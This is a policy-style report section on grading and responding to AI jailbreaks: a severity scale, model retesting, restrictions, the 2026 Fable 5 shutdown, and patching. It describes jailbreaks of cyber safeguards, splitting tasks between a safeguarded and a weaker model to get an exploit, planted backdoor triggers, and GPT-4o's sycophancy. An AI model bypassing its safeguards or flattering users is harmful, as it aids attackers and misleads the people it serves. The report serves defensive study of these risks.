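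After these tests, the developer needs a way to say how serious the finding is. In early July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it had been working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It covers only jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. The grader scores each one on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
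|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools already give the same result (0) | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if misused (4) |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | Only a single software flaw (0) | Many different targets or tasks |
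| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential (0) | Already public, or very easy to find |

Capability gain depends on how much hacking expertise the jailbreak supplies, while ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models it requires. A jailbreak that only a very experienced prompter can reproduce would score low on ease, but it could still score high on capability gain if its output helps professional hackers. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain because the attacker still needs expertise to pick out the useful answers.

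The grader adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. If "several" meant three, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a CJS-1. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. An example of SQL injection, a common attack on websites' databases, is CJS-0 because it comes from ordinary tutorials.

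A finding that scores zero on capability gain is rated CJS-0, and the other factors are not scored. Without this rule, a prompt that unlocked only tutorial material could collect points for being broad, easy to use and already public, and so look serious even though attackers gained nothing from it.

A zero on any other axis does not end the scoring. Because the grader simply adds the scores, a jailbreak that offers a small gain but is broad, easy and public could outscore one that gives expert-level help but is narrow, difficult and secret. Anthropic's remedy is to treat the provisional level as a minimum, which graders can raise but not lower. They might raise it if:

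- a single output is dangerous enough to require a response, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software;
- the developer has no fix available in the near term;
- the jailbreak can be combined with other unfixed flaws to create a much greater risk.

Graders may also use other reasons. They will need this freedom because no axis records whether attackers are already using the jailbreak. A zero on capability gain ends the scoring, and the draft doesn't make clear whether graders can still raise the finding's grade after that. They might want to if a jailbreak that adds nothing by itself supplies a step that another jailbreak is missing.

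The score on the discoverability axis can fall to 0 if a trusted reporter keeps a technique confidential, so a developer can lower a jailbreak's grade by keeping the finder quiet. Since someone else may still find the technique, a grader should give a low score because of secrecy only if there is also reason to think rediscovery would be hard.

### The Log4Shell example and the moving baseline

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show why the baseline matters. Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, is a critical flaw in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to record their activity. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a specially written piece of text.

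Suppose someone had jailbroken a model into finding Log4Shell before the flaw became public. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found it then, so the capability gain would have been large. If the jailbreak had worked on no other flaw, it would have scored 0 for breadth. The grader could still have raised the severity level, because the model had found a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software.

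If someone jailbreaks a model into finding Log4Shell today, the capability gain is zero because every scanner detects the flaw. The scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model has done the same thing in both cases, but attackers now have other ways to get the result.

This approach helps developers avoid overreacting. If a company withdrew a model today because it could find Log4Shell, defenders would lose a useful tool and attackers would use a scanner instead. However, potential victims may still be at risk when a hazard is graded CJS-0, because many people may already be able to carry out the attack. In that case, the victims need protection whatever happens to the model.

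A moving baseline can also hide a gradual rise in what everyone can do. Suppose that each of ten successive models cuts the time an expert attacker needs by 10% from the previous model's level. Each jailbreak looks like a small gain over existing tools, but after the tenth model the attack takes only about 35% of the original time. Mitchell reports that a technique can count as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources needed for a harmful task. A sudden large saving would meet that criterion, but none of these ten small savings would.

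Weak safeguards on one model can lower the severity grade of jailbreaks of other models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also from FAR.AI, tested how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four models reliably. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but an attacker could jailbreak either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. If graders count a cheaply jailbroken model as an existing tool, a similar jailbreak of a better-protected model may appear to add very little. That fairly describes the attacker's options, but it can also make the failure of the better-protected model's safeguards look minor.

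Graders could reduce these problems by scoring capability gain against two baselines. Comparing the jailbreak with today's tools would help a developer decide whether restricting the model is useful. Comparing it with the tools available on a fixed earlier date would show how far the general danger had grown. Software security has a partial precedent in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS separates a flaw's constant properties from those that change over time and those that depend on a particular user's systems (*Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide*, 2023). CJS combines constant and changing properties in one level, so every grade needs a date. Capability gain falls as other tools improve, while discoverability rises if someone publishes the technique.

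### Who should set the grade

The developer usually sees the evidence first, but it also has an interest in a low severity grade. In June 2026, according to CNAS, Anthropic called the Fable 5 finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", while the US government stressed that it came from a "highly credible trusted partner". These descriptions addressed the jailbreak's breadth and the source of the finding, but did not establish what the jailbreak added to attackers' existing tools, which matters more.

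CNAS wants jailbreaks to be graded by the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department. It proposes grading each jailbreak on its universality, its depth, the danger of what it unlocks, and how many people can obtain or reproduce it. All of these criteria except depth overlap heavily with Anthropic's. Government graders have no product to sell, but they may lean towards high grades because the public is more likely to blame them for an attack than for the harm from an unnecessary restriction.

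Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article for security professionals, warns that a scale owned by AI companies will have the same credibility problem as a scoring system owned by software vendors. The writer prefers an independent home such as OWASP, a software security organisation that is developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The writer is a founding member of that project, but the objection to AI companies grading themselves holds whichever alternative is best.

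The article also criticises the four axes for ignoring where the model is used. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. Developers often cannot know where their model is used, so downstream developers have to adjust the severity grade themselves, and Resilient Cyber expects that most will not. Many organisations failed to make this adjustment with CVSS, treating its general severity score as a complete guide to which flaws to fix first. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced repair rules based on CVSS scores with a decision method that gives more weight to circumstances.

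The developer could reasonably set a provisional grade quickly while an outside tester repeats the baseline comparison. The tester would need the actual prompts and the results for the weaker models. The developer should be able to restrict access before this check is finished, but should not dismiss a serious report without it.

Developers have continued to work on a common scale since July. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system similar to CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond closely to three of Anthropic's axes. The Forum could help competing companies adopt the same scale, but its members would still have a stake in the grades. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies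 also plan a new standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027.

### Retesting older models after an elicitation advance

A new elicitation method calls for a wider search, because every older model still available may now be able to do more than its test results indicate. That includes old versions that a developer still runs for existing customers and weights that people downloaded years ago.

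Retesting every released model thoroughly would take too long, so the tester should begin with the models that came closest to a danger threshold in earlier tests. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at hacking tasks that take a skilled human eight hours, and a new harness doubles the length of task that models can complete. A model that previously managed five hours would now reach ten, while one that managed one hour would reach only two, so the five-hour model should be retested first. If two models were equally close, the tester should start with the one whose performance was still rising when its earlier test ran out of budget.

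The doubling in this example is assumed, and real gains vary by model. Qian and colleagues saw a larger gain in the weaker of their two models, so testers should try a few weak models before excluding the rest. Testers can run a short trial on one model from each family, then spend their full budget on the families where the method works. A failed short trial is less informative if the method needs many hours to produce results.

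Testers should give priority to models that many people use or that have weak safeguards. They should also test widely downloaded open-weight models early, because likely targets may need time to prepare. If the original developer has lost interest, a government institute or an independent tester will have to do the work.

Some organisations already test many models in a standard way, which makes retesting easier. Gray Swan has run its chemical and biological misuse tests on 54 models. The bounty programme 0DIN tests each model against every attack that has ever worked, and its *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* reports that 11 of them worked on Fable 5 before its withdrawal. These tests mainly show whether safeguards hold. After an advance in elicitation, testers need to measure the model's underlying ability, preferably on a version that does not refuse requests.

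### What company safety frameworks promise

Many leading developers publish safety frameworks that set out how they will manage severe risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member's framework identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The frameworks set capability thresholds at which a model may require further assessment or stronger safeguards. This approach suits new elicitation methods, which can take a released model past a threshold. It suits jailbreaks less well, because they defeat the safeguards that made the model's release acceptable without changing its abilities.

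Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. It made more specific promises about jailbreaks in *Redeploying Fable 5*. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banking systems, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock, and has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards for independent testing. But it sets no deadline for confirming the severity, so a long investigation could delay the response without breaking the promise.

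Regular reviews can catch hazards that no outsider has reported. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) focuses its analysis of misaligned behaviour on Mythos 5 and a system it calls "Model 2", but includes a section on other models. METR (2025), an independent evaluation group, published a public-domain example framework with a chapter on monitoring after release, which includes a section on independent external evaluators. A developer that adopted such a chapter could add a rule that a major elicitation advance triggers retesting without waiting for the next scheduled review.

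The outside assessment *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) gave low scores to the frameworks of 12 companies, using 65 weighted criteria. It scored written commitments, and a company may do more or less in practice. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded companies' safety work more broadly in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, and OpenAI led in risk assessment because of its broader evaluations and work with external testers. The index gave failing grades to xAI and to two developers of open-weight models, DeepSeek and Mistral.

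## Restricting, rolling back or withdrawing a hosted model

A developer may still need weeks to repair a hazard after confirming and grading it. In the meantime, the developer of a hosted model can limit what people do with it, return to an earlier version or shut it down. Broad measures stop more attackers but also interrupt more legitimate work. In June 2026, Fable 5 was withdrawn from all its users for more than two weeks because one jailbreak had been discovered, although weaker models could produce the same results.

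### Choosing a measure that fits the hazard

O'Brien and colleagues call such measures deployment corrections and sort them into five groups. The table gives examples from each group, with what each measure stops and its drawbacks.

| Measure | Examples | What it stops | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Suspend accounts, or admit only approved customers | Known attackers, or everyone the developer has not vetted | Suspended attackers can open new accounts; an approved list excludes most legitimate users |
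| Limits on frequency | Cap prompts per hour or the number of applications built on the model | Misuse that needs a large volume of output | One harmful answer still gets through; heavy users have to wait |
| Limits on features | Filter answers on a topic, shorten the text the model can process, end fine-tuning | Particular kinds of dangerous output | Filters also block harmless requests; some products stop working |
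| Limits on uses | Forbid high-stakes applications, cut off tools such as web browsing | Harm from a model that acts on other systems | The developer has to know what customers do with the model |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, switch off its machines, destroy the weights | All use through the service | Every legitimate user loses access |

The choice of restriction depends on how the harm would happen. A cap on prompts per hour slows a propaganda campaign that needs thousands of posts, but it hardly affects an attacker who needs a single answer about a pathogen. In that case, a filter that blocks the answer before the attacker sees it is more useful. The filter has to run automatically, because no employee could step in fast enough.

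Developers can also combine measures. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, a company raises its limit on prompts per hour, and users discover that they can now run autonomous agents for long stretches. Journalists find that a political group is using such agents to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. It then spends several months identifying the attackers and tightening its monitoring before raising the limit again.

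This kind of approved list, called an allowlist, lets a developer cut off the public while hospitals keep their access. However, attackers can still reach the model if they hack into an approved account. In a second scenario, attackers use a leaked model to get past a company's filters, and the company decides to cut off its approved customers too because the attackers could hack into their accounts.

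O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for mild measures such as filtering and a high one for shutdown. Early shutdowns caused relatively little disruption. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, which produced false information, after three days. Few businesses had time to build anything on either. Once thousands of products depend on a model, a shutdown can break them all at once, so the developer may hesitate even when the danger is serious.

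### Preparing for a shutdown in advance

If a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' records and the developer suddenly withdraws it, staff need another way to get the summaries. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to agree on a fallback with such customers beforehand, which could be an older model, ordinary software or a human. The hospital should test the fallback on real work, since a prompt written for one model may give poor results on another. The fallback must also be free of the hazard, which rules out an older model if the same jailbreak draws the same dangerous answers from it.

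The developer must also decide who may order a restriction. In a third scenario, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at one in the morning, while the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. By five o'clock the security team has found signs of a hack, and its leader shuts the model down without waiting for approval, because the response plan allows it. Toyota similarly let any factory worker stop the production line by pulling a cord. Giving more people this power speeds up the response but makes an unnecessary shutdown more likely. O'Brien and colleagues let each developer decide how widely to share the power.

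Staff then need to practise the plan. O'Brien and colleagues advise training them on the most likely and the most damaging events, and on general procedures for hazards nobody has thought of yet. A useful rehearsal would include switching some customers to the fallback and calling the cloud partners at a weekend, because a written plan can easily contain an outdated phone number or a fallback that no longer runs.

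Many business customers have contracts that guarantee a level of service. A guarantee of 99.9% availability allows only about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. A developer that owed large refunds after the first hour would be under pressure to restore a dangerous model. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest contracts that permit emergency restrictions, include exceptions to availability guarantees, and set refund terms in advance. They would also require safety-critical customers to have a backup plan as a condition of service.

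### How the US government forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, the consortium Anthropic had formed around Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that officials had not objected.

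Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud providers, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified a number of software flaws for them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly informed Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

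The two sides disagree about what happened on the morning of 12 June. One official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was simple and that people could get the same results from other models.

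At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick under export control law. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on its own staff. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. Its other models stayed available.

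The government apparently wanted the total shutdown. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* account of a call that evening. Lutnick replied "That's the point" when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the order meant the company could not have the model out.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave a fuller public explanation, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises. Sacks said the jailbreak defeated the safeguards separating a consumer product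 from Mythos's hacking abilities. He said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. Sacks also pointed out that Anthropic had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company said it had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor flaws that were already known. It said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, so withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases. It aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to catch misuse through monitoring, for which it kept customers' data for 30 days. Anthropic agreed that a government should be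 able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

Anthropic's later tests, in which weaker models found the same flaws, supported its account of the Amazon finding. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had asked to review Amazon's report, reached a similar conclusion. She thought the model was doing routine defensive work and that any attempt to prevent it would only weaken the model for defenders, according to *Fortune* (Kahn, 2026). Her opinion alone would be limited evidence because Anthropic chose her, but about 100 security professionals, including some at Nvidia, Google and Adobe, also denied in an open letter that Fable 5 had given attackers a unique advantage.

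The tests leave open one of the government's concerns, that a jailbreak shown to find only easy flaws might also help with harder ones. Thezvi, who considers the finding trivial, proposes an experiment to settle this. Testers would take real, unpatched software with a flaw that Mythos had found but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who did not already know the flaw would try to find and exploit it with the jailbroken Fable 5, and others would try with the two weaker models. If only the Fable 5 user succeeded, the government would have had a strong case. Anthropic later said that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it did not describe a test of this kind.

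AISI's result was a better reason for concern than the Amazon report, because it involved openly malicious requests, including some agentic tasks. On the day of the release, the head of AISI's red team, which attacks models to test them, reported "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether this had influenced the order. Anthropic's statement that no tester had found a universal jailbreak was accurate, but it left out AISI's progress.

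### What the shutdown cost and how access returned

The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight, SiliconANGLE reports. The European Union had negotiated for weeks over access to Mythos and lost it within days of Anthropic's offer, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The newsletter Thezvi cites press reports that the administration refused Britain's request for an exemption. It also quotes Alex Stamos, a security executive who organised the open letter, as saying that businesses were signing backup contracts with suppliers outside the United States. The order could also have slowed the repair, since controls of this kind might bar some of the researchers a developer needs to fix the model, as Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier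 AI*.

Anthropic's technical staff arrived in Washington that weekend, but by the following Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the first change came on 26 June, when Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back before the one with more, as the government could vet a list of organisations but not the general public.

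Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier with the government's help. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases but produces more false positives in ordinary coding. When it blocks a request, the user sees a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July. Customers using the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds had to wait until Anthropic re-enabled access on each one.

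In return, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that officials can test the models and their safeguards before release. It also promised to provide computing power and staff for joint research, and to share its reports on attackers before publishing them. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, who saw Lutnick's letter for Reuters, report that Anthropic also agreed to inform the government of malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

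Outside critics faulted both the government and Anthropic. Chatham House called the government's approach volatile and said it weakened security cooperation with allies. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* blamed the lack of a binding procedure for such cases. It also quoted Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, who said Amodei had brought the order on himself by spreading fear about AI. An unnamed source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the model or paused access.

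The order was a poor match for the hazard. It restricted people by nationality, although the concern was a particular behaviour of the model. It also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had the abilities that a jailbreak of Fable 5 might have exposed. Anthropic had a good technical argument but insisted on it at a risky time. Thezvi thinks the company should have taken Fable 5 down under protest while it talked to the White House. A pause of a day or two, with Opus 4.8 as a substitute, would have given outside testers time to check the company's claims and might have spared customers the much longer shutdown.

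### Why OpenAI could reverse its GPT-4o update within days

OpenAI solved a different problem much faster in April 2025 by rolling its model back to an earlier version. The company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that it even supported delusions and destructive ideas.

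OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got past the company's checks. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy under control. The update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead with the release.

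OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. This reduced much of the harm while engineers prepared the rollback, which they started on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours, partly because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. The Decoder (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first and paying users later on Tuesday. The whole response took about four days from the end of the release.

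Returning to the earlier version was reasonable because the update had introduced the problem. OpenAI still had that version ready to run, and millions of people had just been using it without a similar wave of complaints. The company had no sycophancy test to compare the two versions, so the evidence came from users' experience. It showed that the earlier version was better, but not that it was free of flattery.

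Fable 5 had no earlier version to return to, because Anthropic had released it only three days before the directive. Opus 4.8 was available as a substitute, but it could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon, so switching to it could protect only against the stronger abilities that it lacked. Rolling back works well when a bad update caused the hazard, but it is often a poor response to a jailbreak or an elicitation method, because either may work on older versions too. In O'Brien and colleagues' scenario of the model that hijacked requests, the company keeps the earlier versions switched off until it has tested them for the same behaviour.

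### Retiring old versions before they cause an emergency

A developer must keep at least one older version working to be able to roll back. But older versions that customers can still use are also a risk, because their training and testing predate the latest jailbreaks and elicitation methods.

Developers normally remove old versions through deprecation. They announce a closing date, often months ahead, and recommend a replacement. Customers use the notice period to test their products on the new model and rewrite prompts that no longer work. This is far too slow for an emergency, because attackers could keep using a dangerous jailbreak until the model closed. Customer contracts should therefore let the developer skip the notice period when there is a serious hazard.

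Deprecation is more useful before anything has gone wrong. An attacker who can choose among several versions of a model needs only the least protected one that has the relevant ability. Retiring old versions on schedule gives attackers fewer to choose from and leaves fewer to retest when somebody publishes a new elicitation method.

Customers can pin a version, which means their software requests one particular release of a model instead of the newest. A company that has tested a medical product on one version has good reason to do this, because an unannounced change could introduce errors. However, if the developer trains better refusals into a new version, the pinned version does not receive them, and an attacker can choose the old version for that reason. A classifier that runs outside the weights can protect old and new versions, provided that the developer applies it to all of them.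 If the developer cannot do that, it can restrict the old version to customers who already depend on it and whose identity it has checked.

Cloud companies add a further delay. A model version that the developer has withdrawn from its own service may still be available through a cloud partner with a different retirement date. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to keep a record of who has access to each model and where it runs. Without this record, a developer may announce a withdrawal while a copy it has overlooked is still in use.

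Customers can make retirement and emergency withdrawal easier by not depending on a single model. A business that regularly tests its product on a second model can switch within hours. Ideally, the second model comes from another developer, since the order of 12 June removed two of Anthropic's models at once. Switching creates new risks if customers move to a model with weaker safeguards or to downloaded weights that nobody can withdraw.

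After a developer ends access to a model, the weights remain on its machines, where employees can still run the model and thieves can still try to steal it. Deleting every copy, including backups and any held by cloud partners, would remove both risks, but the developer could no longer reproduce the hazard, test a repair or restore the service. Anthropic was able to restore Fable 5 the day after the government lifted its controls because it had ended access without deleting the model. O'Brien and colleagues list destroying the model as a possible measure and mention decommissioning as an alternative when no reliable fix exists. In most other cases it is better to keep the weights under tight security and limit access to the people investigating the problem.

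### Comparing the harm of waiting with the cost of a shutdown

A rough calculation can help a developer decide whether to leave a model online until the repair is ready. Suppose the repair will take 14 days, and the developer estimates a one-in-200 chance each day that someone uses the jailbreak for an attack that causes $2 billion of damage. The expected harm is then $10 million a day, or $140 million over the whole period. Withdrawing the model would cost its users $5 million a day, or $70 million in total.

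As a middle course, the developer could block all requests related to the hazard, which prevents 80% of the harm and costs users $1 million a day in lost work. Over 14 days, this leaves $28 million of expected harm and adds $14 million in lost work, for a total of $42 million.

These figures assume that attackers have no other way to do the damage. If other models and tools would let them cause 90% of it anyway, restricting this model can prevent only the remaining 10%. The table shows the total of preventable harm and lost work in both cases. All the figures are invented.

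| Response during the 14 days | Only this model gives attackers the help | Attackers could do 90% of the damage anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model online | $140 million | $14 million |
| Block related requests | $42 million | $16.8 million |
| Withdraw the model | $70 million | $70 million |

Blocking related requests is the cheapest response in the first case, and leaving the model online is slightly cheaper in the second. Full withdrawal is never the best option with these numbers. But if a substitute model preserved half the original's value for users, withdrawal would cost only $35 million and would be the best response in the first case.

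A short pause can also be reasonable while testers are still investigating. If the developer thinks the two cases are equally likely, leaving the model online for one more day would cause an average of $5.5 million of preventable harm ($10 million in one case and $1 million in the other). A one-day pause costs $5 million, so it is just worthwhile. If tests then show that weaker models give attackers the same help, the developer should restore access quickly. Well before the controls ended, Anthropic's results on the Amazon finding suggested that weaker models did give the same help.

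In practice, the harm from a shutdown varies over time and between users. A hospital without a fallback may suffer most on the first day, while a business may suffer more after a week, when its customers start to leave. A developer loses revenue from a shutdown but may bear little of the damage from an attack, so it may be biased against shutting down. Officials may have the opposite bias.

For the most extreme harms, the calculation depends on probabilities that nobody can measure. If an attack could cost $1 trillion, withdrawing the model at $5 million a day would be worthwhile once the daily chance of an attack exceeded one in 200,000, but a developer could not test whether the true chance was ten times higher or lower than that. For hazards of this size, such as a model that could help someone build a pandemic weapon, it is safer to decide in advance which test results will trigger a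 shutdown than to argue about the odds during the emergency.

### What evidence should justify restoring access

O'Brien and colleagues want extensive testing before a model returns, ideally with outside testers, and a very high bar for any model that has proved capable of causing a catastrophe. They do not say exactly what that bar should be. The evidence should at least address the concern that led to the restriction. The developer has to show that the behaviour has gone after a bad update, or that a jailbreak technique and its variants no longer give attackers meaningful help.

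A high blocking rate helps, but the developer should also publish how many attempts it made, because attackers who automate their attempts can exploit even a 1% success rate. Fable 5's rate of over 99% is more reassuring than this suggests, because Anthropic says the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. But the rate applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, not to AISI's jailbreak.

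Independent confirmation matters because the developer loses money every day the model is offline. CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the change, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers considered both extraordinarily strong. That supports the decision to restore the model but also casts doubt on the decision to withdraw it. Anthropic's announcement gave no figures from CAISI's tests, so outsiders cannot tell how much safer the new version is.

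The government also considered Anthropic's promises of future cooperation. Early access and better information may help officials respond to the next hazard, but they don't show whether the current model is safe. Officials deciding whether to restore a model should assess its safety separately from the company's promises. Otherwise, a company's political relations might lead officials to restore a dangerous model early or delay a safe one for weeks.

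Access can return in stages, as it did for Mythos 5. The developer could start with vetted customers and outside testers, then readmit the public with a cap on use while staff watch for new variants of the jailbreak. It should decide beforehand what would make it suspend access again, such as a confirmed attack or a jailbreak success rate above a set limit. If the hazard came from a faulty update or an accidentally disabled classifier, one successful check may be enough, and restoring access in many stages would only prolong the disruption.

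## Patching a hosted model

Restricting a model gives its developer time to prepare a patch, a change to the model or its safeguards meant to remove a specific flaw. Most patches change the safeguards because a model has no faulty line of code to rewrite. Changing the safeguards is faster than retraining the model, but it leaves the dangerous ability in place.

### Where a developer can make the fix

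The quickest fix is to change the system prompt, as OpenAI did to reduce GPT-4o's flattery while it prepared the rollback. This requires no training, and the developer can undo it just as quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, reports that the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests without a system prompt and 99.53% with the prompt from Anthropic's chat application. With that prompt, the model also refused 0.34% of legitimate requests on sensitive topics, up from none. The tests used single requests, and sustained attacks are harder to stop with instructions. Businesses that use the API write their own system prompts, so a fix in Anthropic's chat application does not protect their products.

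*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) proposes a fix that falls between new instructions and full retraining. The developer trains a short prefix, a small set of extra numbers that the model processes before each request, and leaves the original weights unchanged. In tests on models including the small Gemma-9B, the prefix reduced the success rate of three known attack methods to zero, matching a model with improved safety training. These tests used published methods, which are easier to defend against than attackers who adapt to the patch.

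Safety classifiers take longer to change than instructions, but they are harder to bypass with persuasive prompts because they are separate from the model. An input classifier checks the request, and an output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. After the Amazon report, Anthropic took less than three weeks to train the new classifier for Fable 5 and get the model back online. A classifier can block a family of attacks for every user at once, but any attack it misses still reaches the full model.

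The developer also has to decide what happens to a blocked request. Anthropic routes Fable 5.1's blocked cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 on most of its interfaces, so the user still gets an answer. Anthropic reports that the classifiers trigger so consistently on cyber tests that Fable 5.1 scores almost the same as Opus 4.8. Routing makes each false positive less disruptive, but it is safe only if the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability.

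Attackers may also combine a safeguarded model with a weaker one. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to attack the safeguards, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and never got a complete working exploit from it alone. In four sessions, however, the testers got one by giving a weaker model material that Fable 5.1 was allowed to produce. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided, which would mean the combination adds little, but the company does not report testing this.

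Account enforcement blocks users instead of individual prompts. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer might do this. Repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then a warning and a ban. In the worst cases, an employee reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities. Identity checks make it harder for banned users to open new accounts. Suspending an account takes minutes, but the user may already have received a harmful answer by then.

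Retraining is usually the slowest option, and the only one that changes the model itself. The developer adds examples of the attack, paired with refusals, to the training data. The refusals then work wherever the new version runs, even without a classifier. But the model keeps most of the dangerous knowledge. Changing the weights can also affect unrelated behaviour, so the developer has to repeat its earlier tests.

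Retraining can be more precise if the flaw has an identifiable cause. One such cause is a jailbreak backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone planted during training and that makes the model stop refusing harmful requests. *Patcher* (2026) presents a method that works out the trigger from a single reported failure and then trains the model to ignore it. The paper also tests the method on failures whose cause is uncertain, which matters because a developer cannot tell from one bad answer whether it came from a backdoor or from an ordinary jailbreak, which has no planted trigger to find.

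### How a few attacks become a classifier

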